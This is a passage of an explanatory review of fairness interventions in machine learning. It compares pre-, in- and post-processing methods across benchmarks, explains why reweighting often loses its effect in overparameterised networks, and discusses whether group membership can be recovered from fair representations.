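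An earlier benchmark, by Friedler and colleagues in 2019, can't show which stage is best. It included one pre-processing method, three in-processing methods and no post-processing methods, according to *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024). The Friedler benchmark's more lasting contribution was a warning that results can change meaningfully when researchers split the same data differently into training and test sets.

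### More than two groups, and scores instead of decisions

Most of these comparisons divide people into two groups, but Defrance and colleagues tested more than two. They used a neural network to compare four pre-processing methods, five in-processing methods and group-specific cutoffs on the five ACS tasks. The pre-processing methods were LFR; a repair method that removes the link between features and group; label flipping; and prevalence sampling, which draws more records from some groups and fewer from others.

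A method's disparity here is the largest relative difference between any group's rate and the overall rate. With a disparity limit of 0.1, for example, every group's acceptance rate must be within 10 per cent of the overall rate. The comparison used the best performance each method could achieve within a given limit, which avoids the error of comparing methods with unequal disparities.

When only two groups were compared on the task of predicting public health insurance, label flipping met all three limits for demographic parity and all three for equal opportunity, with no loss of performance. But the untreated model's disparities were only 0.046 and 0.021, so there was little to correct. When Defrance and colleagues required fairness by sex, age and race at the same time, each considered separately, label flipping and prevalence sampling met none of the limits for demographic parity, even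 at their strongest settings. LFR met them, but its AUROC was only 63.0 per cent, compared with 81.2 for the untreated model. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gets 50 per cent.

Those results concern the model's scores. Some organisations use only scores, because a human makes the final decision. Others use the model's yes-or-no predictions, for which the methods ranked quite differently.

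| Required for sex, age and race separately | Group cutoffs | The reduction | Best pre-processing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with decisions within 0.1 of parity | 77.5% | 49.6% | None met the limit |
| Accuracy with decisions within 0.3 of parity | 78.3% | 72.3% | None met the limit |

The untreated model was 78.8 per cent accurate, so cutoffs removed most of the disparity in decisions while lowering accuracy by little more than 1 point. But their AUROC was only about 68 per cent under the same grouping, because they output a decision rather than a graded score and so can't rank people finely. An in-processing method designed for scores kept the full AUROC of 81.2 per cent. The best stage here depends on whether the organisation needs a decision or a score, but pre-processing came first in neither case.

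### How much depends on tuning

A method can also win because the researcher's settings happen to suit it. In *Different Horses for Different Courses*, Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues (2024) revisited a benchmark in which HSIC, an in-processing method, had ranked best overall under a single group of training settings for each dataset. They reran seven in-processing methods on seven datasets, varying the size of the neural network, the learning rate and the number of records processed at once. Under other settings, two of HSIC's rivals did as well or better on Adult. When each method used its best settings, several were competitive on almost every dataset, and all seven were competitive on German Credit.

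Ganesh and colleagues tested no method as pre-processing, so their study can't rank the three stages. They did include the adversarial representation method of Madras and colleagues, but they trained it together with its own classifier and counted it as in-processing. It usually did worse than the other methods, but it was competitive on COMPAS. Ganesh and colleagues suspect that the data format explains the difference. The benchmark turned every category into a separate yes-or-no feature, which gives the encoder far more inputs to compress, and COMPAS had the fewest categories. If they are right, learned representations appear weak partly because of a routine step in preparing the data.

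They argue that when several methods have similar frontiers, developers should choose on other grounds, such as how arbitrary the decisions are. Methods that are equally fair on average can differ widely in how many individual outcomes they leave to chance. On Adult, similarly accurate models produced by ordinary training gave different predictions for 17 per cent of people. The share rose to 32 per cent with Madras and colleagues' method and to 47 per cent with another adversarial method.

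### Comparisons from 2026

Surveys still usually conclude that in-processing offers the best trade-off. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) repeats this view and warns that pre-processing can destroy legitimate patterns in the data. A direct comparison from July 2026 ranked the approaches differently, but it used an unusual kind of training data.

In *Where to Intervene?*, Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) asked which stage of correction works best on artificial records made with differential privacy. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any one person's data can affect what an organisation releases. To make the records, software measures patterns in real ones, adds random noise to the measurements, and generates new records that fit the noisy measurements. Companies already sell such data for use in health care and finance,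 but the noise can make models less accurate and widen gaps between groups.

One study compared three pre-processing, two in-processing and three post-processing methods from AIF360. The data were Adult, COMPAS, ACS income records from Utah and a simulated dataset with known biases. The study trained three types of model at 12 levels of privacy, repeated each experiment with 20 random seeds, and always tested on real records.

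| Stage | Method | Result on the private synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-processing | Reweighing | Stable reduction in disparity, mainly in demographic parity, with some loss of accuracy |
| Pre-processing | LFR | Lowest disparity of the pre-processing methods, large loss of accuracy, occasional failed runs |
| Pre-processing | Disparate impact remover | Little or no effect |
| In-processing | The reduction | Accuracy almost unchanged, moderate reduction in disparity |
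| In-processing | The reduction, grid version | Little or no effect |
| Post-processing | Reject option classification | Large reduction in disparity, moderate loss of accuracy |
| Post-processing | Equalized odds | Large reduction in disparity, limited loss of accuracy |
| Post-processing | Calibrated equalized odds | Varied with the dataset and the measure |

Angelozzi and Arcolezi name reweighing, reject option classification and equalized odds post-processing as the most reliable of the eight. To compare the stages, they took the best method from each and measured its distance from a perfect classifier:

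distance = √(½ × (1 − performance)² + ½ × disparity²)

Performance is accuracy or the similar F1 score, and disparity is the gap in either positive predictions or true positive rates. Post-processing came closer to perfection than pre-processing in 72.8 per cent of 11,088 pairings, and closer than in-processing in 79.2 per cent. Its average margin over pre-processing was modest, at about 0.02. For a classifier that is 80 per cent accurate with a gap of 10 points, removing the whole gap would reduce the distance from perfection by slightly less than that.

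Post-processing had an advantage because Angelozzi and Arcolezi adjusted it on real records, while the other methods used only synthetic ones. They repeated the test with privately generated records for the adjustment and reached the same conclusion. Tuning the two in-processing methods didn't change the overall ranking either. Angelozzi and Arcolezi suggest that noise affects post-processing less because it adjusts the model's predictions instead of learning a correction from distorted data. That explanation applies less to clean data, which is the usual setting, so the result is weak evidence about how the methods compare there. None of the stages helped with every measure. On average, the corrections slightly increased the difference in accuracy between groups.

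Combining two stages of correction doesn't necessarily help. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) reports experiments in which a model was trained with an in-processing method until its disparity fell below a set level, and then post-processed. On two tabular datasets, the combination occasionally did slightly better than either method alone, but generally performed between the two.

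### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Data | Main criteria | Methods (pre / in / post) | Where pre-processing ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islam and colleagues | Adult, COMPAS, German Credit | Five measures of fairness | 7 / 8 / 3 versions | No overall winner; high cost on Adult for demographic parity |
| Chen and colleagues | Five datasets, eight tasks | Four measures of fairness | 5 / 3 / 3, plus one combined | Reweighing most dependable, but best in only 13% of cases; LFR lost the most performance |
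| Cruz and Hardt | Five ACS tasks, MEPS | Equalized odds | 2 / 3 / 1 | Behind both other stages |
| Defrance and colleagues | Five ACS tasks, one school dataset | Seven measures of fairness | 4 / 5 / 1 | Rarely reached low disparity with more than two groups |
| Ganesh and colleagues | Seven datasets | Demographic parity, equalized odds, equal opportunity | 0 / 7 / 0 | Not tested, though a learned representation usually trailed |
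| Oldfield and colleagues | Three datasets for labels, Adult for a model | Mainly demographic parity | 4 / 0 / 0 | Not compared with other stages; reweighing and optimized preprocessing did best |
| Angelozzi and Arcolezi | Four datasets, made private | Demographic parity, equal opportunity | 3 / 2 / 3 | Usually behind post-processing; reweighing reliable |

The studies disagree most about post-processing, but they did not all test the same kind of method. Cruz and Hardt, and Defrance and colleagues, set cutoffs on scores and allowed a gap between groups. The equalized odds method in the studies by Islam, Chen, Angelozzi and their co-authors starts from yes-or-no predictions and changes some of them at random. This discards information, as Woodworth and colleagues had warned. The hiring company's original decisions used a cutoff of 60 per cent for everyone. If it keeps only those decisions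 and randomly changes some of them to satisfy equalized odds exactly, its accuracy can reach at most 64.3 per cent, compared with 70.5 per cent if it uses the scores. This probably explains much of Islam and colleagues' low opinion of post-processing. It also fits the results of Chen and colleagues, where this method was best in only 4 per cent of cases while reject option classification, which uses scores, was among the leaders.

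The term "pre-processing" is just as broad. LFR lost a lot of accuracy or other predictive performance in all four studies that compared it with later corrections, on old and new data and under several criteria. Its poor reputation therefore seems deserved, at least for the standard software. Reweighing did well in both studies that singled it out in such a comparison. A ranking of stages thus depends heavily on which method represents each stage.

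The ranking also depends on the scoring rule. Under Angelozzi and Arcolezi's formula, a classifier with 80 per cent accuracy and no gap (a distance of 0.141) ranks above one with 85 per cent accuracy and a gap of 15 points (0.150). A lender who cares mostly about accuracy would choose the second. Cruz and Hardt avoid having to weigh accuracy against disparity by comparing accuracy at each level of disparity. Their design is therefore the most persuasive for someone who has already decided how large a gap to allow.

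None of the seven studies compared reweighing with the best score cutoffs at the same level of disparity. Agarwal and colleagues' 2018 experiment came closest, but its cutoffs aimed for exact equality, while reweighing often left a substantial disparity.

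## Why reweighted data can leave the classifier unchanged

Reweighing makes group and label independent in the training data, but a classifier trained on that data can still treat the groups very differently. Kamiran and Calders's example of ten job applicants is small enough to check this by hand. Suppose a classifier sees only the type of job each person applied for and predicts whichever outcome was more common among past applicants for that type of job.

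| | Original records | After reweighing | After massaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board (3 men, 1 woman): hired / rejected | 4 / 0 | 3.75 / 0 | 4 / 0 |
| Healthcare (2 men, 1 woman): hired / rejected | 2 / 1 | 2.25 / 2 | 1 / 2 |
| Education (3 women): hired / rejected | 0 / 3 | 0 / 2 | 1 / 2 |
| Men the classifier accepts | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Women the classifier accepts | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
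| Gap | 60 points | 60 points | 40 points |

The classifier trained on the original records has a 60-point gap, larger than the 40-point gap in the labels. Reweighing lowers the estimated chance of being hired in healthcare from 67 to 53 per cent, which is still above 50, so no decision changes. Massaging lowers that chance below 50 per cent, so the classifier rejects two men and a woman it used to accept, and the gap narrows to 40 points.

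No other set of positive weights could get the gap below 40 points. The company hired everyone who applied for a board job and nobody who applied for an education job, so weights cannot change the majority outcome in either category. They can only change the classifier's decision on healthcare jobs.

The same thing can happen with any classifier. Let f(x) be 1 if the classifier accepts people with features x, and 0 if it rejects them. Group a's acceptance rate is then

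P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = Σ over x of f(x) × P(X = x | A = a)

Reweighing can influence f, but it does not change the applicants' features. Three of the five women still want education jobs, and none of the men do. When features are proxies for the group, making A and Y independent in the training data does not make Ŷ independent of A.

### Reweighing as a pair of cutoffs

Reweighing has a clearer effect on a learner that can see the group. Imagine an ideal learner, which works out the exact probability of each label from the data it receives. Reweighing multiplies the frequency of every record by W(a, y), so by Bayes's rule the learner's odds for a person with features x in group a become

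weighted odds = [W(a, 1) × P(x, a, Y = 1)] / [W(a, 0) × P(x, a, Y = 0)]

= [W(a, 1) / W(a, 0)] × original odds

The learner accepts people whose weighted odds are above 1. In terms of the original probability, that means accepting everyone in group a above a cutoff of

t_a = W(a, 0) / [W(a, 0) + W(a, 1)]

For women in the ten-applicant table, the cutoff is 0.67 / (0.67 + 1.5), or about 0.31. For men it is 2 / (2 + 0.75), or about 0.73. Training an ideal learner on the reweighed data therefore gives the same decisions as training it on the original data and then applying these cutoffs. The cutoffs are equivalent to the log-odds shift that Ionescu and colleagues studied.

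If the job-type classifier also used sex as an input, reweighing would change its decisions. One of the two men who applied for healthcare jobs was hired, so each has an estimated 50 per cent chance of being hired, below the men's cutoff of 73 per cent. The classifier would reject both and accept the three other men and two women, leaving a gap of 20 points.

Post-processing searches over pairs of cutoffs like these, whereas reweighing uses a single pair calculated from the groups' base rates, regardless of how the scores are distributed. For the company that scored 100 applicants from each of two groups, with base rates of 60 and 20 per cent, reweighing gives cutoffs of about 69 per cent for group a and 27 per cent for group b. These happen to produce the same decisions as the company's equal opportunity cutoffs, so the accuracy is also 75.5 per cent. The gap in acceptance rates falls from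 55 to 25 points.

That may be a reasonable compromise, but nobody chose it. A company that wanted a gap of 10 points could get it by also rejecting a random third of the people in group a who scored 80 per cent, which would give an accuracy of 71 per cent. Reweighing has no setting that produces this result. This fits Agarwal and colleagues' finding that reweighing often left a substantial disparity even though their classifiers could use the group attribute.

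A different pair of cutoffs can sometimes leave the same gap with fewer errors. With ten applicants the scores are too coarse to show this, but suppose there were many applicants, half of them women, with finely graded scores and the same cutoffs. Rejecting a man with a 73 per cent chance of success adds 0.46 expected errors compared with accepting him, and accepting a woman with a 31 per cent chance adds 0.38 compared with rejecting her. Lowering both cutoffs slightly could therefore leave the gap unchanged and reduce errors.

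### When the learner cannot see the group

Kamiran and Calders wanted classifiers that make decisions without A. An ideal learner without A cannot apply one multiplier to women and another to men, so it applies an average to everyone with the same features:

weighted odds = original odds × [Σ over a of W(a, 1) × P(a | x, Y = 1)] / [Σ over a of W(a, 0) × P(a | x, Y = 0)]

The average depends on how many of the people with those features belong to each group. The next table uses the weights from the ten-applicant example and assumes, for simplicity, that among people with the same features, women make up the same share of the hired as of the rejected.

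| Women's share of people with the same features | Cutoff |
|---|---|
| 100% | 31% |
| 90% | 36% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 10% | 69% |
| 0% | 73% |

The correction now depends on which group a person's record resembles instead of which group the person belongs to. A woman whose record looks like a typical man's faces a cutoff of 69 per cent, compared with 31 per cent if the learner were given her sex. A man whose record looks like a typical woman's benefits from a cutoff of 36 per cent.

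If the features contain no information about the group beyond what the label contains, both sums in the formula equal 1 and reweighing has no effect. Xi and Yu's proof assumes this condition, under which any classifier that uses only X achieves separation with or without weights. Reweighing without A therefore needs proxies to work, but proxies also let a classifier reproduce the disparity.

### Models that fit every training example

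So far the learner has worked with probabilities, and changing the weights changed those probabilities. Large neural networks can behave differently. Reweighing is a form of importance weighting, a general technique in which training minimises

Σ over records of weight × loss

A simple model usually has to get some records wrong, and the weights influence which ones. An overparameterised model, which has many more adjustable parameters than training records, can often fit every record. If every loss is close to zero, multiplying some by 2 and others by 0.67 makes little difference. A classifier that copies the label of the most similar training record is an extreme case, since it gives the same answers whatever positive weights the records carry.

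The usual loss for classification never quite reaches zero, so there is still something for the weights to act on. But their effect fades. Let m be the margin, the log-odds that the model gives to the correct label. Once m is large, the loss is approximately e^(−m), and

w × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w))

A weight of w therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by ln w, which is about 5.5 for a weight of 256. This matters a great deal early in training, when margins are around 1 or 2, but hardly at all once they reach the hundreds. Theorists had proved that a linear model trained without regularisation approaches the max-margin classifier, the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest records on either side. That boundary depends only on where the records lie, so reweighting them does not change it.

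In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) tested whether realistic networks behave the same way. They trained an image classifier on 5,000 photographs of cats and 5,000 of dogs, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of one animal to 256:1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the share of test images that a network classified as dogs followed the weights. After 1,000 passes through the data, that share no longer had a clear relationship to the weights. Weights made little difference even when 5 per cent of the training labels were wrong, because the networks could fit the wrong labels too.

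Networks trained with different weights also mostly agreed on individual images. On average, 82 per cent of the 17 differently weighted models gave the same label to a test image, compared with 78 per cent of networks that differed only in their random starting points. The first figure is somewhat inflated because each of the 17 models was a majority vote of nine networks, which smooths out random differences.

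Byrd and Lipton weighted the two classes, not demographic groups, so their experiment does not test reweighing directly. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later developed a formal theory of the effect in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. Vo (2025) also found the effect in a small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, where networks with weights as extreme as 128:1 converged on similar predictions after about 230 passes through the training data.

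Vo also compared two models on artificial data in which the classes form interlocking crescents. Logistic regression draws a straight boundary and cannot separate the crescents, so the weights still affected its final boundary. The weights had no effect on the final boundary of a small neural network, which could separate the crescents. This may explain why reweighing can do well in fairness benchmarks built on Adult or COMPAS, where a simple model cannot fit every record.

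### Larger networks and smaller groups

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, studied weights that balance demographic groups. They trained networks to tell blond hair from other hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men, so a network can do well on average by using sex as a clue to hair colour. The weights gave each of the four combinations of sex and hair colour equal influence. Like Kamiran and Calders's weights, they make group and label independent in the weighted data, but they also make the two labels equally common.

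The researchers varied the width of the network and recorded the highest error rate among the four combinations. On new images, this was 25.6 per cent for the smallest network and more than 60 per cent for networks large enough to fit all the training images, even though the larger networks had a lower average error. Blond men had the highest error rate, so the largest networks failed to recognise most blond men in new images as blond, despite classifying every blond man in the training data correctly.

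Sagawa and colleagues attribute this to how much each network has to memorise. A network that uses sex as a shortcut gets most images right and needs to memorise only the exceptions, such as the few blond men. The hair itself may be a less clear signal, so a network that relies on it has to memorise difficult images from every group. Training tends to favour the solution that needs less memorisation. Small networks cannot memorise the exceptions, so reweighting pushes them away from the shortcut. In simulated data, larger models no longer harmed the smaller groups once those groups were made as large as the others.

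These results address a slightly different problem from the hiring example. Nobody claims that the hair-colour labels are prejudiced, and the aim is to reduce errors in the worst-served group, not to equalise acceptance rates. But equalized odds compares the same four error rates, so the failure matters to anyone who hopes that weights will close the gap in error rates between groups.

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves a broader version of the result that includes weights which change during training. The idea is easiest to see in a linear model with more coefficients than training records and a squared-error loss. Each training step adds a multiple of each record to the coefficients, so the total change is always a combination of the records. If no record is a combination of the others, exactly one such change fits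 them all. The weights affect only how quickly training reaches that solution.

As a demonstration, Zhai and colleagues trained a linear model with 784 coefficients on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. The model ended with the same coefficients whether they used ordinary training, fixed weights or adaptive weights for the images. They extended the proof to very wide neural networks, whose predictions with and without reweighting become almost identical as the width grows.

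The proof assumes that training continues indefinitely and that the weights settle at positive values. It does not cover massaging, because massaging changes the labels the model has to fit. Massaging will change a network that fits every record, but the network will also learn every label that massaging falsified.

### Regularisation and early stopping

Weights keep their effect if something prevents the model from fitting the training data perfectly, such as an L2 penalty or stopping training early. An L2 penalty adds the squared size of the model's parameters to its loss, which discourages very large margins. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) tested both methods in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, using group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which keeps increasing the weight of groups with high losses. The table gives accuracy on CelebA for the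 combination of sex and hair colour where the model was least accurate.

| | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| L2 penalty 1,000 times stronger | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Regularisation helped group DRO because the network could no longer fit every example, so which groups the method weighted most affected the result. It did not help ordinary training, which traded accuracy on the rare group for average accuracy. Fixed weights also helped in one comparison. After tuning the penalty and the stopping point, Sagawa and colleagues got 83.3 per cent accuracy on the worst-served group with fixed weights and 47.8 per cent without them, while average accuracy fell only from 94.9 to 92.9 per cent. On a language task, however, fixed weights did slightly worse than ordinary training on both measures, because they emphasised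 the rare group so much that accuracy on the other groups fell.

Weak regularisation is not enough to make the weights matter. Zhai and colleagues prove that if a wide network with an L2 penalty can still bring its average squared-error loss on the training data below a small value ε, its predictions differ from those of ordinary training by an amount that shrinks in proportion to √ε. In their six-digit demonstration, a weak penalty made no difference, but one 100 times stronger did. Byrd and Lipton object that the effect of a weight then depends on the size of a penalty that has no obvious connection with it. A developer who calculates that hired women should count 1.5 times cannot tell from the formula which penalty would produce that effect.

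Dropout, a form of regularisation that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not restore the effect of the weights in Byrd and Lipton's experiments or in Vo's. Vo found that an L2 penalty restored some of the effect when the training data contained equal numbers of cats and dogs, but when the numbers were unequal, the weights did not correct the imbalance, with or without the penalty.

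Early stopping is easier to adopt where training is already short. Byrd and Lipton also adapted BERT, a pre-trained language model, to recognise paraphrases. The models with the most extreme weights took more than 100 passes through the data to settle on a stable share of positive predictions, whereas developers typically stop after three or four. Weights may therefore still have a considerable effect in ordinary use. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) presents a simplified mathematical model of this early effect in overparameterised networks. Zhai and colleagues are more pessimistic, and cite benchmarks of real applications in which weighting methods did not significantly improve on ordinary training even with early stopping.

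Changing the loss function can also preserve the effect of reweighting. Zhai and colleagues describe a loss that falls as a power of the margin, 1/m^α, instead of exponentially. Since w/m^α = 1/(m/w^(1/α))^α, a weight divides the margin by a fixed factor instead of subtracting a fixed amount, as it does under an exponential loss, so it still matters when margins are large. Others have shown that this works for linear classifiers.

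### Removing records instead of weighting them

A developer can also balance the groups by subsampling, which means discarding records until every combination of group and label is the size of the smallest, and then training as usual. Discarding a record can change the final model even when reweighting it would not, because the model no longer has to fit that record. In a max-margin classifier, the records nearest the boundary determine where it lies. Subsampling may remove some of these records, whereas reweighting with positive weights keeps them all.

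On CelebA, subsampling kept only 3.4 per cent of the images. Sagawa and colleagues trained a large network on them, and its error rate was 15.1 per cent in the group where it did worst, compared with 25.6 per cent for the best small network trained on all the images with weights. Average error was about 11 per cent for both. Subsampling left fewer images from the larger groups to memorise, which weakened the network's tendency to rely on the shortcut.

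In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared the two approaches on four datasets: photographs of birds, pairs of sentences, online comments and CelebA. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and ran each combination five times. The results below are averages over the four datasets, and accuracy again means accuracy on the worst-served group.

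| | Ordinary training | Group weights | Group subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the best settings | 73.5% | 78.4% | 78.8% |
| Loss without early stopping or a strong L2 penalty | 9.4 points | 12 points | 1.5 points |
| Loss if the developer chooses settings by average accuracy | 15.6 points | 17.2 points | 10.4 points |
| Minutes per pass through the data | 39 | 33 | 5 |

With careful tuning, weighting did as well as subsampling. Without early stopping or a strong penalty, weighting lost most of its accuracy advantage over ordinary training, while subsampling lost almost none. Idrissi and colleagues therefore recommend trying subsampling first. They also point out that early stopping makes weighting resemble subsampling. They applied the weights by drawing records at random, with rare groups over-represented, so when training stops early, the network has seen the rare records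 many times but only some of the common ones (about 44 per cent on CelebA, by their estimate).

A drawback of subsampling is that it discards data. Among the ten job applicants, the smallest category, rejected men, has one member, so subsampling would keep four people. CelebA still had more than 5,000 images after subsampling, and the networks had already learned general visual features from a much larger collection. A lender with a few thousand records and several small groups would have much less to work with. The third row of the table also shows that every method depends on group information to choose its settings, even if the final classifier never uses it.

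### Retraining only the last layer

The other remedy leaves most of the network unchanged. The earlier layers of a neural network turn an image into a list of features, and the last layer combines those features into a prediction. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) suspected that networks that rely on a shortcut have often learned the right features too, but give them too little weight in the last layer.

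The researchers tested this on pictures of water birds and land birds against backgrounds of water or land. In the training data, bird and background matched 95 per cent of the time. An ordinary network correctly classified 73.8 per cent of pictures in the combination it handled worst, such as water birds on land. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 93.7 per cent, close to the 95.5 per cent of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. Even a network trained only on pictures where bird and background matched reached 94 per cent on grey backgrounds, compared with 38.4 per cent on the usual pictures.

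Their method, deep feature reweighting, follows from this:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way.
2. Set aside a small dataset, which the network has not seen, with equal numbers from each combination of group and label.
3. Freeze the earlier layers and train a new last layer on that dataset, which amounts to fitting a logistic regression.

Kirichenko and colleagues report that retraining the last layer on new data matches or beats more elaborate methods on standard benchmarks and takes far less computing time. Their results were significantly worse when they used the original training set instead. The method can't recover features that the network never learned. In one test, a simple handwritten digit in the top half of each image perfectly predicted whether the bottom half showed a car or a truck. The network's features then contained little recoverable information about the vehicle.

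*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) points out that the method also depends on a balanced dataset in which the shortcut does not work. For a hiring model, that means finding enough people in every combination of group and outcome, including the rarest, and keeping them out of the original training data.

Weights can be useful again when retraining only the last layer, because it has far fewer parameters than the full network and may be unable to fit every record. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies how to choose the best weights for this retraining when the records outnumber the parameters. A developer with too few people in the rarest combination could weight the available records instead of discarding most of them.

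## Whether group membership can still be recovered from a fair representation

Reweighing leaves proxies for group membership in the data, whereas a fair representation, Z, is meant to remove them. Z guarantees demographic parity only if it is independent of the group attribute A, which is hard to check. Chouldechova and Roth warned in 2018 that a user with a more powerful model than the one that cleaned the data might recover the group from the cleaned data. Auditors and regulators would then struggle to certify any cleaned dataset as safe.

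### Why defeating one adversary is not enough

Madras and colleagues' limit on a vendor's disparity assumes the best possible adversary, but adversarial training uses one particular network, which must keep adjusting as the encoder changes. If that network guesses group membership no better than chance, we know only that this network failed. Its success gives a lower limit on how much the representation Z reveals about group membership, so it can't provide the upper limit that a guarantee needs.

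Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed that an adversary's failure to predict the group can be misleading. Their encoder turned tweets into representations, and a classifier used these to predict whether each tweet had originally contained happy or unhappy emojis. The group attribute was race, which was estimated from the tweeter's location and choice of words. They balanced the data so that guessing would be right half the time.

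During training, the adversary's accuracy fell to about 50 per cent and stayed there. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new network, the attacker, to guess race from the finished representations. The attacker was right 56.0 per cent of the time, compared with 49.0 per cent for the adversary, although both had the same architecture and used the same tweets. The attacker also outperformed the adversary when the encoder was trained for a second task, predicting whether a tweet mentioned another user, and when the attribute to guess was gender or age.

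| Task and group attribute | Attacker's accuracy, ordinary encoder | Attacker's accuracy, adversarially trained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Emojis, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

A vendor could use the attacker's guesses as decisions, accepting everyone it assigns to one group. Even at 56 per cent accuracy, the groups' acceptance rates would then differ by 12 percentage points, and at 63.1 per cent the gap would be 26 points.

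Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries, adversaries with more influence on the encoder, and several adversaries at once. Five adversaries reduced the attacker's accuracy on race from 56.0 to 54.8 per cent in the emoji task. With ten, the encoder could no longer learn the task. No setting worked best in every case, and none stopped the leakage completely.

Some of the leakage was specific to the sample. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019), Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues repeated the gender and age experiments. After adversarial training, attackers were still 53 to 54 per cent accurate on held-out tweets from the same collection. On other Twitter collections, blogs, hotel reviews and social media posts, they were mostly at or near chance, although one reached 55.1 per cent for age on blogs. Attackers on the encoder trained without an adversary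 did little better on the new texts. Barrett and colleagues conclude that researchers must test for leakage on new samples.

They did not retest race, for which Elazar and Goldberg's attacker had reached 59.7 per cent in a test with tweets not used in the adversarial training. They also trained all their attackers on the original tweets. A vendor with blog posts by people of known age could train an attacker on those posts instead, so an attack that fails to transfer from tweets to blogs does not prove that the blog representations contain no information about age.

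An encoder can also hide the group without removing it. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (2021) examined two adversarial methods on the Adult dataset. A new network with the same architecture as the adversary could not predict sex from Z, but it could do so easily after standard scaling, which subtracts each feature's average and divides by its standard deviation. For example, the encoder might give men values around 0.00040 on some feature and women values around 0.00055. A network may miss such a small difference until scaling enlarges it. Vendors often scale data before training, so they could reveal the group by accident.

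### Encoders that cannot lose information

Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, argue that many encoders cannot remove A even in principle. Their theorem uses mutual information, I(X; A), which measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about A. It is zero only if the two are independent. If an encoder is deterministic and each of its layers is one-to-one, meaning that different inputs always produce different outputs, then

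I(Z; A) = I(X; A)

If no two records share the same Z, someone can in principle recover X from Z. Any method of guessing A from X then works equally well starting from Z, so Z reveals at least as much about A as X does. It can't reveal more, because the encoder computes Z from X alone. Z and X therefore reveal the same amount about A.

Cerrato and colleagues apply this to networks with sigmoid or tanh activations, which squeeze numbers into a fixed range but keep different numbers different. They say it holds even if Z has fewer dimensions than X. That requires assuming that the weighted sums in each layer also keep different records distinct, which they don't always do. For example, adding two features gives the same result for (1, 2) and (2, 1). The assumption is often reasonable, because almost any choice of weights keeps a finite number of records distinct. But an encoder that gives a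 feature a weight of zero loses that feature.

There are several ways out of the theorem:

- **ReLU.** This common activation turns every negative number into zero, so it can merge different records. Training may still have trouble using this. When the features are discrete, I(Z; A) can take only a limited number of values, so small adjustments to the encoder usually leave it unchanged and give the training algorithm no direction to follow.
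- **Finite precision.** A computer rounds the sigmoid's output to exactly 1 once the input is large enough.
- **Quantisation.** The encoder deliberately rounds Z to a few possible values, which many people then share.
- **Noise.** If the encoder adds randomness, people with different features can end up with the same Z.

The theorem also does not establish how hard it is to recover group membership. An encoder may make the groups' representations so similar that no practical classifier can separate them.

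### Searching for the group in eight representations

To find out, Cerrato and colleagues built a testing library called EvalFRL and used it on eight methods and six datasets: Adult, COMPAS, German Credit, a bank's marketing records, and ACS income data from Alaska and Hawaii. The experiment took about 225,000 model fits and 110,000 runs of automated machine learning (AutoML), software that tries many types of model and settings and keeps the best. For each method and dataset, the procedure was:

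1. Split the data at random into two-thirds for training and one-third for testing, and do this 15 times.
2. For each split, choose the settings that predict the label best with the fairness term switched off.
3. Retrain the method with 11 different weights on fairness, from 0 to 1.
4. Take the representations from the network's second-to-last layer and have AutoML search for the best way to predict A from them.
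5. Test that prediction on the held-out people.

| Type of encoder | Methods | How well AutoML recovered A |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy | VFAE, ICVAE, BinaryMI | Close to guessing at high fairness weights |
| Quantised, no noise | DetBinaryMI | Close to guessing at high fairness weights |
| Deterministic, not quantised | DebiasClassifier, NVP, Deep Domain Confusion, LFR | Well above guessing at many or all fairness weights |

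VFAE is the variational fair autoencoder, and ICVAE is a related method. BinaryMI makes each unit in a layer output 0 or 1 at random, with probabilities that the network learns. DetBinaryMI replaces the random draws with rounding, and its success suggests that noise isn't essential. DebiasClassifier is an adversarial method like that of Madras and colleagues. NVP collects information about the group in a single variable and sets that variable to zero, and Deep Domain Confusion penalises differences between the groups' representations.

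The split between the methods fits the theorem well, but a method the theorem doesn't cover can still fail to remove group membership. When Cerrato and colleagues gave DebiasClassifier ReLU activations, it still did not remove group membership consistently. They also chose every method's settings with the fairness term off, so a developer who tuned for removal might do better. The LFR result applies to the AIF360 version, which returns the same continuous values for a given person every time. Drawing one prototype at random for each person would add the noise that this version lacks.

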